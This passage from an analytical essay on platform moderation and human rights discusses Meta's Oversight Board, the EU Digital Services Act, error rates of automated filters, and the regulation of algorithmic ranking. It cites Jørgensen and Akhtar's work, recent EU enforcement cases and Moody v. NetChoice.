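This is a good reply to the complaint that the Board hears too few cases, and the changes to Meta's notices support it, but it is less convincing against the criticism that the Board is a private tribunal. The European Court depends on dozens of governments, none of which can close it alone, while the Board depends on one company and its current funding runs only up to 2027. Meta also decides what information the Board reasonably needs and has refused some of its requests. Helfer and Land themselves warn that Meta could use the Board to look accountable and so avoid stricter regulation.

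The Board's scope excludes Meta's ranking of posts, its political advertising, and removals that Meta makes to comply with local law. The last exclusion is particularly relevant to Jørgensen's argument, because it can keep the Board out of cases where a state has made the company judge what is illegal. The Board may therefore be least useful where Jørgensen and Akhtar most want outside supervision.

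### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024, turns much of what the Danish institute asked for into law. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 14 requires platforms to set out their restrictions, and how they moderate, in clear language. They must enforce these rules proportionately and with due regard to fundamental rights.
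- Article 17 requires a statement of reasons when a platform restricts a post. It must tell the user whether the decision rests on the law or on the company's terms, whether automation played a part and how to contest it.
- Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Software alone may not decide the complaint.
- Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, for little or no money. The platform must engage in good faith, but the outcome does not bind it. Users can still go to court.

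Article 17 requires platforms to tell users whether they broke the law or a company rule, which Jørgensen and Akhtar said users often could not determine. Articles 17 and 20 together meet the institute's minimum, and Article 21 goes beyond it by adding a reviewer outside the company. The bodies under Article 21 are meant for ordinary disputes, whereas hardly any user can obtain a decision from the Oversight Board. However, platforms can decline to follow these bodies, while Meta must obey the Board's decisions on individual posts.

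The DSA does less to regulate the content of platforms' rules. A company may still ban lawful speech if it explains the ban and enforces it properly. Public supervision under the DSA only partly matches what Jørgensen and Akhtar had in mind. The European Commission and national regulators mainly oversee how platforms' systems work, and do not routinely check whether a company correctly judged a particular post to be illegal.

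In *Tech-giganter og menneskerettigheder*, a Danish essay for a national research project on power in Denmark, Jørgensen welcomes the stricter duties in the EU's new laws but expects their value to depend on supervision and enforcement. She draws this warning from the GDPR, which she finds has still not given people effective protection against social media companies' collection of their data.

The Commission's case against Meta shows that enforcement can be useful but slow. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly hard to report illegal content, which took between 11 and 20 clicks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, recounts that Meta disagreed that it had broken the law, but made binding commitments in November 2026 and avoided a fine. Reporting will take two clicks, and users who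 appeal against a removal will be able to explain themselves and attach evidence. Meta had already begun letting users add context to appeals in 2023, on the Oversight Board's recommendation, which suggests that the earlier version did not satisfy the Commission. Meta has four months to make the changes, more than three years after the DSA began to apply to it.

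## Automated filtering and ranking

Large platforms leave much of their moderation to software, which can remove a post after some people have seen it, block the upload so that nobody sees it, or leave the post up but rank it so low that hardly anyone comes across it. The 2020 report by Jørgensen and Akhtar covers all three, but its proposals work much better for removing and blocking than for ranking.

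### How a content filter makes mistakes

The simplest filters detect copies of known material. As the LexTech Institute explains, a program can turn a known image into a digital fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprints of new uploads. PhotoDNA finds copies of known child abuse images in this way. The program can do this without interpreting what an image shows, but it only finds copies of images already in its database.

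Companies can also use a learned filter, which engineers typically train on many examples that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden. The filter picks up patterns that go with each label and gives every new post a score. The company chooses the score above which the software deletes a post or sends it to a human reviewer.

Such a filter detects features common in forbidden posts, which are only a rough guide to whether a particular post is unlawful. A racist slur looks much the same in an insult as in a complaint from its target, while an insult in a new code word may get through. Jørgensen and Akhtar therefore expect even sophisticated filters to remove both too much and too little. Lowering the threshold for removal catches more unlawful posts but also more lawful ones.

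Jørgensen and Akhtar also wrote that algorithms cannot understand context. That claim is now too strong, because current language models can often distinguish a quotation from a threat. But they may not be able to identify a joke between friends, and even a small error rate matters when unlawful posts are rare.

Suppose users publish 10 million posts a day, of which 10,000 are unlawful. The numbers here and in the table are invented. At the low threshold, the filter catches 95% of unlawful posts and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones. At the high threshold, it catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.05%.

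| Invented example | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful posts flagged | 9,500 | 7,000 |
| Unlawful posts missed | 500 | 3,000 |
| Lawful posts flagged | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Lawful share of all flagged posts | 91% | 42% |

At the low threshold, the filter correctly leaves 99% of lawful posts unflagged, but about nine in ten of the posts it flags are lawful because lawful posts are far more common than illegal ones. This imbalance could also help explain why most of the deleted comments that The Future of Free Speech examined were lawful. If software deleted many of them, most could be lawful because illegal comments are rare, even if the company had no fear of fines.

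The same filter would do much better on posts that users had already reported. If half of 10,000 reported posts were unlawful, the low threshold would flag 4,750 of the unlawful posts and only 50 of the lawful ones. The real result would probably be worse, because lawful posts that get reported are often hard to judge. Human review would help too. At a minute each, checking the 109,400 posts flagged at the low threshold would take about 230 people an eight-hour day, which a company of Facebook's size could afford.

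### Blocking a post before anyone sees it

An upload filter's mistakes are harder to discover because readers never see the blocked post and so cannot object. Jørgensen and Akhtar report that the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression considers such filters unlikely to be compatible with free expression, even if people monitor them.

Their own position is less strict. They think platforms may use filters to stop people from re-uploading content already assessed as illegal, and that the law may sometimes require this. For content that nobody has assessed, they repeat the Danish institute's recommendation against upload filters. The institute limited this recommendation to companies that have taken "reasonable measures" against illegal content or otherwise met their legal duties.

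The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Når digitale platforme skal begrænse ytringsfriheden* (2019), a fact sheet that lists Jørgensen as a contact, criticised two draft EU laws, on terrorist content and copyright, for calling for proportionate use of filters without explaining how platforms should achieve it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice partly answered that question for copyright in *Poland v Parliament and Council*. It held that a filter which could not adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones would be incompatible with freedom of expression. It also held that the law could not make platforms block material whose illegality they would have to assess independently, a limit close to the one Jørgensen and Akhtar draw.

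The Christchurch video is a hard case for that line. In March 2019 a gunman used Facebook to livestream his attack on the Al Noor Mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Users copied the video to other platforms in many versions and sizes. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of them at upload, so about 300,000 were posted before Facebook removed them.

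A rule that allows filters to block only known content would have permitted most of this blocking, but it could not have stopped the livestream, because nobody had assessed it yet. Even copies were difficult to block, because cropping a video can defeat an exact fingerprint, while looser matching may also catch news reports. Jørgensen and Akhtar accept that automated techniques can be necessary in such a case, but do not say whether this includes filters that judge new material.

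They also leave open who has to make the first assessment. New Zealand's chief censor classified the video as objectionable a few days after the attack, when it had already spread around the world. A sensible compromise would let a platform block copies immediately on a provisional judgment, as long as a public authority quickly confirms or reverses it. This exception need not extend to ordinary disputes about hate speech, because few posts are as clearly unlawful as a killer's own film of a massacre.

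### What each user gets to see

Algorithmic curation, the automated selection and ranking of what each user sees, affects every post on a platform. In the introduction to the 2019 book, Jørgensen treats a company's power to hide what people would have wanted to see as no less important than its power to remove what they would not. She quotes the media scholar Robin Mansell, who writes that citizens cannot "protest about the absence of content which they cannot discover". The author of a deleted post may notice that it has gone, but people who needed a report about a local hospital won't know to complain if their feed leaves it out.

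Freedom of expression includes a right to receive information, and Jørgensen and Akhtar worry that users may see little or nothing of important social and political stories. They also cite the special rapporteur, who asked whether some forms of curation could interfere with the right to form an opinion. Such a finding would be serious because the ICCPR allows no restrictions on the right to hold opinions, while it lets states restrict expression under the three-part test. The threshold for interference must therefore be high, since otherwise every newspaper front page would count as interference.

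Jørgensen and Akhtar give filter bubbles as an example of their concern. In a filter bubble, an algorithm uses data about people to steer them, without their noticing, towards news and debates that confirm their opinions. Experiments give this idea only limited support. In a 2023 Nature study, Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from like-minded sources in Facebook users' feeds by about a third during the 2020 US election campaign. The users' political attitudes did not measurably change.

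More recent experiments on X did find that ranking affects users' political attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile political content 1,256 users saw over ten days. This shifted the users' feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, but did not become significantly more hostile to the other party. The algorithm also demoted posts from traditional news media.

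These results suggest that Jørgensen and Akhtar were right to worry about ranking, but that the filter bubble describes the problem poorly. The demotion of news supports their concern about access to information more directly. In a later Danish essay, Jørgensen puts more weight on reports that algorithms favour controversial content over content such as nuanced political analysis because controversy attracts more attention. This fits the evidence better than the filter bubble does, since controversial posts often come from people the reader disagrees with. Many experts remain more worried than the experiments alone would justify. Those interviewed for *Algorithmic content recommendation*, a report on Nordic and Baltic perspectives, feared that ranking fuels polarisation, but interviews cannot establish that it does.

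### Why an appeal fits ranking badly

Jørgensen and Akhtar do not expect the law to make tech giants give up filters and automated selection. They want minimum requirements and suggest considering substantive and continuous human control over the systems and their development. This would include an effective complaint system and detailed transparency reports, with formal rules on what companies must disclose.

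Jørgensen and Akhtar propose the same set of measures for filters and for ranking. The measures suit filters well, since a user can ask a person to reconsider a deletion. They are difficult to apply to ranking, though this is an inference from how feeds work and Jørgensen and Akhtar do not argue it.

Suppose a Danish environmental group finds that its posts reach half as many people as they did last month. This may have happened without any decision about the group, because the platform started giving more weight to video or other people posted more. The software ranks each post separately for each user, so the same post can be third in one feed and four-hundredth in another. The group also can't say where its posts ought to have been, because no ranking is neutral, and even a chronological feed favours people who post often.

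An appeal can still work when a platform deliberately demotes a particular post or account for breaking a rule, because the platform can explain the decision and remove the penalty. Ordinary ranking requires evidence about the whole system, such as experiments that compare what people see under different settings. Continuing human control and good transparency reports could provide some of this evidence, so they are the more useful parts of the proposal for ordinary ranking.

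### The DSA's rules on ranking

The Digital Services Act makes a similar distinction. Jørgensen's 2023 CPH Tech Policy Brief on the law explains that the duty to give reasons also covers posts that a platform demotes for breaking the law or its terms. This includes shadow banning, where a platform hides a user's posts without telling them. The DSA regulates ranking in general mainly through five other articles. All but Article 27 apply only to the largest services, those with more than 45 million users in the EU according to *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*.

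| Article | What a platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main criteria its recommender system uses and their relative importance |
| 34 | Regularly assess systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and users' wellbeing |
| 35 | Take measures to reduce those risks, which can include changing the recommender system |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user |
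| 40 | Give regulators and qualified researchers access to data |

Jørgensen welcomes the option to avoid profiling, but she says it must be easy to use and has doubts about its enforcement. Another reason for caution is that turning the algorithm off in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues did not reverse its effects, apparently because users kept following the accounts they had found through it.

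Jørgensen also wanted the European Commission to set criteria for the risk assessments, since the DSA does not specify in detail how companies should carry them out. A later case supports her view, because it suggests that a company can keep reporting a problem without doing much about it. In a press release about scam advertisements, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission found that the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments.

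In the most important case about ranking, the Commission reached the preliminary view in November 2026 that TikTok's "For You" feed could draw users into "rabbit holes" of videos about subjects such as sadness and body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators analysed around 20,000 videos and deliberately focused on those that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. The alleged harm came from repetition. Of TikTok's own remedies, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want, and less on signals such as how long they watch.

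An appeal about a single video could not have dealt with this problem. But the case also illustrates an objection by Del Campo, Garay and Zara (2025), in *CELE submission to the Office of the Special Rapporteur*. They argue that the DSA treats lawful speech as a risk for companies to manage, and that authoritarian governments could use similar laws to silence dissidents. Asking users what they want to see is a fairly safe remedy because it leaves the choice with them. If a regulator told TikTok to show fewer videos about sadness, it would restrict access to lawful speech, including for people who find such videos comforting. A regulator should have to justify such an order under the three-part test.

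The Commission has not yet issued a final decision on TikTok's feed. According to Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*, the Commission was also still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram in July 2026.

Outside researchers could check such claims if they had the data. Slaughter and May's earlier note, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, describes the Commission's concerns about researchers' access to public data at both companies. Since 29 October 2025, separate rules have also let approved researchers request certain non-public data to study systemic risks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, which eucrim describes as the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The grounds included X's misleading blue checkmark and its failure to give researchers access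 to public data.

### Is ranking the company's own speech?

American law gives platforms a stronger defence against regulation of their feeds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The First Amendment protects those choices, and a state may not override them merely to create what it considers a better balance of views.

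This is a good argument against a law that tells Facebook which opinions to promote. It is weaker for a feed that only predicts what will keep someone watching, and the majority expressly declined to address algorithms that respond only to how users behave. TikTok would have to show that its feed expresses the company's own view of what is worth seeing.

Under European human rights law, states can regulate ranking even if it is partly the company's speech. The European Convention protects companies' expression, but a state may limit it if the limit passes the three-part test. The European Court of Human Rights has also held, in cases about broadcasting, that states have a positive obligation to secure media pluralism. Requiring a company to explain its feed's criteria and offer a version without profiling is a mild restriction by this standard, because the company can still recommend what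 it likes to users who want its recommendations.

The comparison with newspapers also has a drawback for the companies. Jørgensen points out in her Danish essay that social media have no responsible editor and are not subject to media law. A platform that claims an editor's freedom raises the question of why it should not accept an editor's liability. But Europe would be unwise to impose that liability for every post, because this would encourage platforms to remove too much.
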